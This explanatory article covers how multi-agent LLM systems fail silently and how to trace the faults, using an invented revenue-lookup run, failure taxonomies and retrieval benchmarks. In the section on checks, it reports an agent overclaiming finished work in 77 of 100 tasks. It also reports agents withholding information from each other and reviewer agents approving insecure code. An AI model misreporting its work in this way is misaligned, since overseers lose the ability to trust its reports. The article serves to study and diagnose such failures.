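# Failures in multi-agent LLM systems: how they arise, why they go unnoticed and how to trace them

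## What a multi-agent system is and how a run proceeds

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents work on one task and pass results to one another. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools. An LLM generates a continuation of the text it is given; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. One agent might plan the work while others search the web, run calculations or check a draft. Such systems now write software, research business questions and prove theorems. A run can end with a fluent answer and no error message, but the answer can still be wrong because one agent made a mistake many steps earlier.

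### From language model to agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, a context and tools it can call. The instructions, or prompt, set out the agent's role and task. The tools let it do things the model cannot do on its own, such as open a file or look up a price. The context is all the text the model receives for one call: the instructions, the history so far, any documents the system has fetched, and the results of earlier tool use. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a fact missing from the context can reach the output only if the model learned it in training.

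A tool call is a structured request by an agent to outside software, such as a search engine, a database or a code runner. To run a search, for example, the model generates a short piece of text that names the tool and the query. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context as more text. Then the model runs again on the longer context. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "harness", describes this loop as planning, acting and observing, repeated until the task is done.

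Retrieval means fetching documents, records or stored memories and placing them in an agent's context. The older method runs a single search for the passages most similar to the question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes agents that instead search in several rounds, adapting each query to what the last one found. With either method, the model works from whatever was retrieved, which may include a passage about the wrong year that reads much like one about the right year.

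*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of the field, writes the loop as an update rule. At step $t$ the agent has a memory $m_t$, receives an observation $x_t$, takes an action $u_t$ and gets a tool result $o_t$. Its next memory is $m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t)$, where $h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t)$ and $\psi$ is the procedure that stores new experience. The rule doesn't require $\psi$ to check whether $o_t$ is true. Unless the designers add such a check, a wrong result enters the memory just as a right one does, and the agent carries it into later steps.

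### Pipelines, orchestrators and debates

Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent when it runs two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The agents may do this by sending messages or by editing a shared file. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions are still two agents, because each has its own context.

In a handoff, one agent passes work or results to another. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the main agent calls a tool, the tool starts a second agent, and the second agent's result comes back as the tool's output. The main agent typically gets only the finished result, without the searching or reasoning behind it.

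In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the order of the steps in advance. Willison's *Building effective agents*, which summarizes guidance Anthropic published in December 2024, gives the example of one model call that writes a document and a second that translates it. Companies favor this arrangement for customer service. A first agent sorts the incoming query and sends it to a specialist agent, often with the whole original context. Reid and colleagues see little room for miscommunication in this handoff.

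An orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In Anthropic's Research feature, the orchestrator is called the lead agent. It reads the user's question, drafts a plan and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan could be lost. It then starts several subagents, each with its own part of the question, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent then either starts more subagents or ends the research and passes all the findings to a final agent, which adds citations.

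Anthropic found that the message assigning work to a subagent needs to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes wrote only a short instruction, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

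Agents can also work as equals. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate as agents evaluating and comparing candidate solutions until they reach a consensus. With no agent in charge, one that alone holds a fact has to persuade the others. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four Claude agents had to do this. The evidence that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the deciding facts were scattered among them. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts came close to 100%.

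Real systems mix these arrangements. They often add a checker, an agent that accepts another agent's output or sends it back. They also commonly add a shared store, such as a database, that every agent can read and write.

### Why use several agents

Some tasks split into parts that do not depend on each other. When Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent system was asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, it divided the list among subagents and found the answers. A single agent that searched for one company after another did not find them. The system used Claude Opus 4 for the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents.

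Another reason to use several agents is to keep their contexts separate, because output tends to get worse as irrelevant text piles up in a context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that needs to look up an order. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, so a second agent reads it and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. This keeps the support agent's context short, but if the summary leaves out the clue to the customer's problem, the support agent has no way to find it.

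Developers also split work so that each agent can specialise. An agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, and a role that requires strict rule-following is hard to combine in one prompt with a role that requires brainstorming.

But every extra agent adds a point of failure, a prompt to maintain and more handoffs. An orchestrator with three workers has three channels where details can be lost. If all four agents exchange messages directly, there are six, and $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its multi-agent versions typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment, it assigned planning, coding, testing and reviewing to different agents, and they spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

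More agents also mean more places where the state of the work (the record of what is done and what is true so far) can differ. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that two agents may edit the same file in incompatible ways, neither aware of the other. Whether extra agents improve the answer depends on the task, and developers sometimes remove them. In October 2026, Anthropic published advice on when to merge subagents back into the main agent.

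### A run that goes wrong

Suppose a user wants the 2025 revenue, in euros, of Veldra, an invented company that reports in US dollars. The true figure is 540 million dollars, or 450 million euros at an invented rate of 1.20 dollars to the euro. Four agents handle the request: a planner (the orchestrator), a searcher, an analyst and a checker.

The planner receives the question and asks the searcher for Veldra's total revenue in the financial year 2025. The searcher calls its search tool with the query "Veldra annual report 2025". The top result is a report that Veldra published in March 2025, so it covers 2024. The searcher opens it, finds total revenue of 480 million dollars, and replies to the planner that Veldra's revenue is 480 million dollars according to the annual report, without mentioning the year.

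Next the planner asks the analyst to convert 480 million dollars to euros at 1.20 dollars per euro. The analyst calls a code runner, which returns 400, and correctly reports the result as 400 million euros. The planner sends the calculation to the checker and asks it to confirm the conversion. The checker repeats the division, gets the same result and approves it. The planner then tells the user that Veldra's revenue in 2025 was 400 million euros.

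Every tool call succeeded and every agent replied normally, so a monitoring screen would show a completed run. But the answer is 50 million euros too low, because it pairs the year 2025 from the user's question with a number from a document about 2024. The two were combined in the planner's context, where nothing marked the mismatch. The analyst and the checker never had the report.

A fault is a mistake or defect in the system or the run. The symptom is what someone notices at the end, in this case a revenue figure that disagrees with Veldra's accounts. The root cause is the fault that started the chain of events leading to the failure.

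The root cause of this run's failure is the searcher's choice of the 2024 report. The run had two other faults. The reply left out the year, which took away the planner's best chance of noticing the mistake. The checker was assigned to check only the arithmetic, and Anthropic observes that a verifier is only as good as its criteria. With the right report, the run would have produced the right answer despite both of these faults. The search engine had ranked the older report first, but the planner had asked for 2025 and the searcher had the report open in its context, so the searcher was the first agent to make a mistake.

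A converted figure that is 11% too low looks like the result of a bad exchange rate, so someone who started from the answer would probably suspect the analyst, who made no mistake. Having the checker also verify the year would be a sensible repair and would catch other errors of this kind, but the searcher would still open the wrong reports.

To find the cause, an investigator reads the trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, messages, tool calls and results in one run. Veldra's trace would fill a page or two, but the 150 traces that human experts read for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Those traces came from five open-source systems running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

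Running the system again may not reproduce the error either. According to Ma and colleagues, this is because a model can give different outputs for the same input, tools can return different results, and the agents decide the order of the work during the run. Automatic retries also change the course of a run. On a second attempt, the searcher might open the correct report, and the user would get the answer 450 million euros even though nobody had fixed the system.

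### Where such systems run in 2026

Most organisations that use agents do not yet connect them on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for the Australian government, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding tools start worker agents for parts of a job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is consistent with this, though it covers deployed agents of every kind and predates the current models. It draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems. In 68% of cases the agents took at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

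Anthropic says its coding tool, Claude Code, sends subagents to search a large codebase while the main agent keeps working. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents in parallel on the same question, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on one codebase. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of about $20,000.

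*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the largest of these examples, from November 2026. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. Anthropic had completed an earlier version of the project in September. In the first attempts at that version, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

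Programming and formal proof have automatic checks that the Veldra run lacked. A compiler or test suite exposes many mistakes within minutes, and the proof language Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Reid and colleagues contrast this with fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the output. Company research is closer to law, because no program rejects a genuine revenue figure from the wrong year unless someone has written a check for it.

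## Recognising a failure: silent errors, kinds of failure and their frequency

The Veldra run was a silent failure. It ended normally and gave no error signal, but the answer was wrong. Other failures are easier to notice. When ordinary software cannot continue, it raises an exception, which stops the run or leaves a message in the log. A timeout ends a run that has used up its allotted time, often because of a stall, in which the agents keep waiting, retrying or repeating steps without making progress.

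### How many failures are silent

Ma and colleagues measured what share of failures were silent rather than visible using MAESTRO, their test suite from January 2026. The suite has 12 multi-agent systems of three to six agents each, taken from the official examples for popular agent-building software. The systems plan trips, research stocks, write marketing plans and answer questions. Ma and colleagues ran each system at least 20 times and stopped any run that reached ten minutes. They used small, cheap models: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. To study accuracy and failures, they concentrated on three systems that worked on the same questions, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers.

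| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Error signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% | No |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | No |
| Empty prediction | 15.96% | Not necessarily |
| Exception | 6.38% | Yes |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Yes |
| Other | 0.54% | Unclear |

Ma and colleagues class about three quarters of the failures as silent, counting only the first two rows. They treat empty predictions as explicit failures, presumably because any reader would notice a blank answer. But a system can return a blank answer without raising an error, and counting empty predictions as silent raises the share to 91%. The distinction matters because a one-line check catches a blank answer, whereas someone has to know what the task required to notice an incomplete one.

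These are shares of the failures, not of all runs, and they vary by model. GPT-4o mini tended to give complete answers that contained wrong facts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests catch many programming mistakes, but only the kinds someone thought to test for. Bai, Waseem and colleagues looked for security flaws in code that had already passed its tests (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, September 2026). Four multi-agent and three single-agent systems, all running GPT-4o mini, worked on the same 150 Python tasks. In each task, the system had to write a secure version of some insecure code or repair a known vulnerability. Twenty runs produced no valid output, which left 1,030 traces.

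The researchers checked each piece of code at four levels. At level 0 the code has to parse, and at level 1 it has to pass the available functional tests. Level 2 is a scan by Bandit, a program that looks for security problems in Python code. Level 3 is a score that estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code. A run was a candidate silent failure if its code passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2, level 3 or both. Of the 252 candidates, manual review confirmed 170, with 115 from multi-agent systems and 55 from single agents, and rejected the other 82 as false alarms.

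In one task, a program built a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) from text typed by a user. An attacker could add a second command to that text, and the program would run it. The agent's patch limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but still passed the text to the shell. All the tests used harmless inputs, so the patched program produced the expected output.

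Reviewer agents rarely caught such flaws. In another task, the planner's instructions left out a rule that users may open files in only one folder. The engineer agent wrote the program from that plan, and the reviewer agent approved it after checking that it did everything in the plan.

The 170 failures are 16.5% of the traces, but this percentage doesn't estimate how often coding agents write insecure code. After the first 50 tasks, Bai and colleagues chose further tasks to fill gaps in their list of failure types. Their method also can't find flaws that both Bandit and the exploitability score miss, and GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the coding models of late 2026.

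### What each check can miss

The most direct check is to compare the system's answer with a reference answer, a correct answer prepared in advance. Anyone who knew the correct figure of 450 million euros would have spotted the error in the Veldra answer at once. But users mostly ask questions whose answers they don't have, so reference answers are mainly useful for benchmarks and prepared test questions. A faulty run can also produce an answer that matches the reference. If Veldra's revenue had been the same in both years, the answer would have matched even if the searcher had opened the wrong report.

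When agents are supposed to change something, such as a booking or a database record, an investigator can check the final state for the change. This catches omitted actions, which leave no error in the log because the agent never made the call. Missing tool calls accounted for more than half of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a July benchmark of tool-using agents. But the final state may not show what the agent did before reaching it. For example, an agent that emails the wrong customer and then the right one can leave a correct record.

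The agents' report that the work is done is a poor substitute for checking the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports failure counts for recent models on 100 research tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of the tasks.

Tests are easy to repeat, but they can be superficial. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program written by ChatDev, a multi-agent system that imitates a software company. The program compiled and passed the system's review phases but was unusable because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

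A judge model is a language model that grades another system's output. It can assess open-ended work for which nobody has written a test, but only from what it is shown. A judge given only the question and the final answer could not have detected that Veldra's figure came from the 2024 report. Longer records can also mislead a judge. In some of the MAESTRO runs, one agent found the right answer and another kept rejecting it until time ran out. Ma and colleagues warn that a judge reading the history afterwards may see the correct answer and mark the run as a success. They also found that judges disagree about how to classify failures.

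### Why one success is weak evidence

Running the same task several times shows whether a success is repeatable. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 80% of the time and each run is independent of the others. The probability that it passes five runs in a row is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

If a system fails on 20% of requests, a developer who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs 14 runs. If the system fails on 5% of requests, the developer needs 59.

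The probability of at least one success in five runs is $1 - 0.2^5$, or more than 99.9%. The same system therefore looks almost perfect on this measure and unreliable on the other. One success may be enough for a programmer with a good test suite, who can use the tests to pick out the attempt that worked. But a user who receives a single answer needs the system to be right every time.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that scores individual models as agents, reports both measures over three trials. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks at least once, but only 75.2% in all three trials. The figures for GPT 5.6 were 84.3% and 62.9%. Both models scored higher than their predecessors on each measure, but the gap between the two measures was wider.

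The Claude figures also show that tasks differ in difficulty. The model succeeded in all three trials on 75.2% of the tasks, failed all three on 8.7% and had mixed results on 16.1%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, the 75.2% would imply a success rate of about 91% per run, and it would fail almost no task three times. Rerunning a task helps to reveal mixed results, but not a failure that occurs every time, because the results are consistent.

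Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, found a larger spread on a harder task, diagnosing faults in cloud software. Their single agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, solved 89% of the scenarios at least once, 74% in a majority of runs and only 51% in every run.

Repeating a run cannot expose an error that every run shares. If the search engine always ranks Veldra's older report first, the searcher may open it each time, and five identical wrong answers will seem to confirm each other. Comparing different systems does not fully solve this problem. On 26 of the tasks in the security study, three or more of the seven systems left the same type of vulnerability in the code. Those cases made up 107 of the 170 confirmed failures. All seven systems ran the same model on the same tasks, so their agreement was weak evidence that the code was safe.

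### MAST: sorting failures by reading traces

Once an investigator knows that a run failed, a shared vocabulary helps to describe how. The best known for multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere published in 2025. Six experts built the taxonomy from the 150 long traces mentioned earlier, recording what went wrong and comparing notes until further reading turned up nothing new. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this.

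Three annotators then applied the draft categories separately to small batches of traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88.

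To label more traces than people could read, Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as a judge model. It agreed with the human experts on 94% of labels, but kappa was only 0.77, because most failure modes are absent from most traces and two labellers would often agree by luck. The judge found 77% of the failures that the humans had marked. It went on to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, with these results:

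| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
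| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

The groups account for about 44%, 32% and 24%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), among others, still uses figures from an older version (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%). The percentages add up to 100% even though one run can receive several labels, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of runs.

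Veldra's run would probably receive three labels. The searcher opened a report for the wrong year, which comes closest to disobeying the task specification. It then withheld the year from the planner, and the checker verified only part of the result. The labels describe what went wrong, but they do not rank the three faults or show that the first led to the failure. Similar symptoms can also have different causes. Cemri and colleagues point out that a fact may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the system cut it from the context.

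The percentages describe an older generation of models. GPT-4o produced the largest share of the traces, about 44%, and the rest came from GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. The mix of failures also varied by system. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT, which also simulates a software company, had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but about one and a half times as many in verification.

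### MAST on newer models

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many of them come from how the system is organised. A partial test came in February 2026, when Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent diagnosing outages in cloud software. This was a single agent, so the results say nothing about how newer models work together. They do show how much the pattern of failure depends on the model:

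| Model | Share of true causes found | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of traces and Kimi-K2 in 7%, while Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-OSS-120B also acted against its own reasoning in 94% of traces, compared with 31% for Gemini. MAST classifies this mismatch between reasoning and action as inter-agent misalignment, but these runs each had only one agent. The same mismatch in a multi-agent trace may therefore have a cause other than communication.

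Sebin and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones. Repeated steps, the most common mode in the original MAST data, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Someone diagnosing an outage often has good reason to check the same measurement twice. Incorrect verification was a better warning sign because it was more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, but Sebin and colleagues still list it among the flaws that don't necessarily make a run fail. A label in a failed trace is a lead to follow up, and it is more informative if the investigator knows how often it appears in successful runs.

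*Claw-Eval* used its own eight categories to sort 648 cases in which a 2026 model had failed a task in all three trials. The largest category, at 21.9%, was missing information gathering, in which the agent acted on an assumption without reading the data it was given. Failure to get past a tool error accounted for only 8.2%.

### What bug reports add

For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (October 2026), Li, Bahsoon and Chen searched developers' reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. They extracted 1,196 failure episodes, each describing a single fault, from 229 projects. The projects include single agents as well as multi-agent systems. The searches ended in August 2025, so this evidence also predates the current models.

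The researchers first drew up a list of failure types from 397 cases in the research literature, then extended it to 65 types to cover GitHub cases that did not fit. The most common type on GitHub was failure of an external tool or service, at 26.3% of episodes, followed by the agent misusing a tool, at 14.9%. In 47.5% of episodes, the main responsibility lay outside the agent.

By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. They also examined 50 episodes individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%), so the exact share that MAST misses depends on the method. But every MAST mode matches at least one of their types, and MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

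Separating agent faults from outside faults helps with repair. When a tool call fails, the agent may have supplied a wrong argument, the service may have been down, or the service may have returned a garbled reply that the agent accepted without checking. The symptom looks much the same each time, but a better prompt helps only if the agent was at fault. In a sample of 50 cases, Li and colleagues found 17 with a visible fix. In all ten cases with an outside cause, developers made the repair outside the agent.

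### Why the two pictures differ

The two datasets differ in which failures could be observed. Cemri and colleagues had complete traces, so they could notice an agent ignoring a message even when nothing crashed. They also concentrated on failures that better system design could reduce. But benchmarks usually run in a prepared environment where the tools work, which leaves few chances to observe an expired password or a changed service interface.

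Bug reports over-represent faults that are easy to notice. A rejected request produces an error message that a developer can paste into a report, while a user who reads that Veldra earned 400 million euros, and doesn't know the figure is wrong, has no reason to write one. The search terms, which included "crash" and "timeout", added to this bias.

In Li and colleagues' own data, how often a kind of failure appears depends heavily on the source of the cases. They applied the same 65 types to research papers and to GitHub. External tool failures made up 2.8% of the cases in the papers and 26.3% on GitHub, while planning failures made up 8.1% in the papers and 0.7% on GitHub.

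Neither dataset measures how common these faults are in deployment, which would require a representative sample of runs from systems in use, including successful ones. Cemri and colleagues chose their first traces to reveal as many different failures as possible, and their larger collection came from benchmarks. Li and colleagues had no record of the number of runs behind the bug reports, and they warn against reading their percentages as prevalence.

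An organisation that wants to know its own failure rate can draw a random sample from all its runs and have someone check the answers against the original sources. The sample has to include runs that appear to have succeeded, because failures like Veldra's would be among them.

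## Checking what was retrieved

When checking an answer against the original sources shows that it is wrong, the material the agents retrieved is a good place to start looking for the cause. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how retrieval affects groups of agents that debate an answer. The agents ran on open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and answered the same questions with and without retrieval. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require facts from several documents. Retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% (a drop of 33 to 44 points, with 95% confidence). Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

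More than a third of the debates still failed with retrieval, so it helps to know where retrieval can go wrong. An agent writes a query, and a search engine or database finds and ranks documents. The agent or the harness then selects passages and adds them to the context, and the model uses them to write an answer. A fault at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer, but the traces differ.

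| Step | Fault | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the query | No search | A claim that could have changed, with no query about it |
| | Query drift | A name, date or condition from the question is missing from the query |
| Searching | Empty results | No documents, sometimes with a success message |
| | Irrelevant documents | Results about another subject |
| Ranking | Stale or copied documents on top | The right document appears low in the list |
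| Selecting | Wrong document opened | The right document was in the results but the agent did not open it |
| | Search ended too early | Part of the question has no evidence |
| Placing in the context | Old and new versions together | Two values for the same fact |
| | Passage cut | The agent opened the document, but the key passage is missing |
| Using | Good evidence ignored or misread | The context contains the right fact, and the answer contradicts it |

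A wrong fact in a relevant document is harder to detect because the trace looks normal at every step. Someone has to compare the document with a second source to find the error.

Most research on these faults tests a single search agent, which does the same job as Veldra's searcher but answers the user directly.

### Missing and drifting queries

Sometimes the agent never searched for the fact it got wrong. In an example from *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), a user wants a five-day itinerary in Normandy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When the user asked directly whether the museum would be open, the same model found the closure.

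Their benchmark, from October 2026, tests eight models on deaths of public figures and on officials leaving their posts. With the models' own search tools and high reasoning effort, accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 points lower when the request did not mention the person than when it asked about them directly. Most of the agents that failed had never searched to check whether the person was alive. Claude Opus 4.7 made no searches in 23% of these cases, even at high effort. An investigator who reads only the retrieved documents will miss this fault, so it helps to list the claims in the answer that could have gone out of date and look for a query about each one.

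Query drift is a gradual move away from what the user asked. In *SoK*, a survey of agents that control their own retrieval, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) warn that delegation makes drift worse, because a planner may word a sub-question in a way that the retrieving agent cannot resolve. The query drifted slightly in the Veldra run when the searcher changed the planner's "financial year 2025" to "annual report 2025", which also fits a report published in 2025 about 2024. Such drift is easy to spot if the user's question, the planner's message and the searcher's query are laid out one under the other.

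Automatic measures of drift are less helpful. They convert each query to numbers that represent its meaning and use these to calculate how far apart the queries are. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the best systems changed their queries most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median change of 0.38 per step, while the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano had 0.10 and seldom recovered from a poor first search. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found more drift between the first and last queries when users left out most of the details, but notes that this does not measure how far the queries were from what the user wanted.

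### Stale, copied and irrelevant documents

A similarity search can rank an outdated document above the current one. This is common in an agent's memory, where a new version of a fact may sit beside the old one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with facts that had changed over time, such as an athlete's team. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions about the current value.

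Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version stayed in the context, and one of the two models that read the results answered worse than before the sorting. Murshed also compared two memory systems that returned the same top statement for every question. One had deleted the outdated versions and the other had kept them. When the statements carried no dates, accuracy differed between the two systems by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for the other. An investigator therefore needs to read everything that reached the context, even if the top result is correct.

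Deleting old versions works only if the system identifies that two statements describe the same fact. A rule that matched full names put the current version first 97% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as a surname.

Web search can also return stale pages, because a service may reuse a copy it saved earlier. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four AI search services on 90 web pages. Anthropic's replies included when it had fetched each page, and the study found stale answers for at least 20 pages. The services from OpenAI, Google and xAI gave no fetch times, so the researchers could not reliably tell whether an answer was stale or wrong for another reason. Developers can avoid this problem in their own systems by recording when each document was published and fetched.

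*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a fix in which a language model sets a cut-off date for each time-sensitive query, and the system moves newer documents up the list. With a cut-off of January 2026, the system would have ranked Veldra's March 2025 report below the correct one.

*EchoSpec* (2026) reports that copies of a claim fill the top search results and end the search early. Three search agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy, but in 20% to 31% with eight. The agents weighed the evidence well once they had it. An investigator should therefore treat five web pages that repeat the same press release as one source, and trace them back to that release.

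Irrelevant search results can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it knew the right one from training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the correct answer from the search results. All the models then did worse than they had without search.

### Searches that stop too early or run on

Some agents answer before they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) did this in 76.5% of their runs on a benchmark called SeekBench.

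Other agents keep searching long after it has stopped helping. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open models in August on 830 difficult questions. People had already marked which documents in the collection were sufficient to answer each question. Most searches brought in no new evidence, and failed runs went on far longer than successful ones. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33. A long list of searches in a trace therefore doesn't show that the agent was thorough.

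The agents often recognise that a result is useless, but *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that they rarely stop when they do. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of the quality of the evidence.

A more promising repair is to define what counts as enough evidence. In the multi-agent research system of *Don't Stop Early* (2026), each step has its own conditions for sufficient evidence, set before the step begins. *Harness-Search* (2026) adds an auditor agent that tries to write the answer from the evidence collected so far. If something is missing, the auditor names it and the search continues.

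### Evidence that was found but not used

Liu and colleagues call a failure a retrieval gap if the agent never found any of the sufficient documents, and a utilization gap if it found at least one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up between 52% and 64% of the errors for five of the six models, and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's accuracy was almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (69.2% and 68.6%), but most of DeepSeek's errors were retrieval gaps. A developer who knew only the accuracy could not tell whether to improve the search or the use of its results.

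These shares include runs that ended without an answer. Excluding those runs lowers Kimi's share of retrieval gaps to 24.4%, so it helps to separate unfinished runs from wrong answers before counting.

With stored memory, unused evidence may be the larger problem. In most of the failures in *MemTrace* (2026), a simple search could find the necessary memory. But memory systems can also fail to retrieve what the model needs. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes postcards to a childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the memory system returned a note that she writes them during "certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe". This was a retrieval failure because the model's context lacked the information needed to answer no.

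### Supplying the correct evidence by hand

An investigator can separate these two kinds of failure with a simple test:

1. Find a passage that answers the question, and check that it is correct and complete.
2. Ask the agent the question without any documents. If it already gives the right answer, the rest of the test will reveal little.
3. Replace the retrieved documents with the correct passage, change nothing else, and run the agent several times.
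4. If the answer becomes right, suspect retrieval. Check whether the passage was in the collection, in the search results and in the agent's context, to find where it was lost.
5. If the answer stays wrong, suspect the way the agent uses the evidence.

For Veldra, the investigator would give the searcher the report on 2025. The final answer would then be right, which points to a fault in retrieval. Giving the report to the planner instead would bypass the searcher's reply, so it would mask any fault in that handoff as well as the one in retrieval.

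*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) applies a finer version of the test to a system called RetailRAG. The researchers supplied the correct sources, the correct plan, the correct intermediate answers or all the correct evidence, one at a time. With all the evidence, RetailRAG answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, so its main difficulty was finding the evidence. *CoSearch* (2026) tests ranking alone by moving any retrieved documents that contain the answer to the top of the list and letting the agent continue.

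The second step is also useful for stored memory. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares answers with and without the retrieved memories to see whether the memories made the answers better, worse or no different.

If the agent had the evidence but misused it, one possible repair is to write the answer again from scratch. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a separate model call writes the final answer from only the original question and the retrieved text, so mistakes in the agent's earlier reasoning don't carry over.

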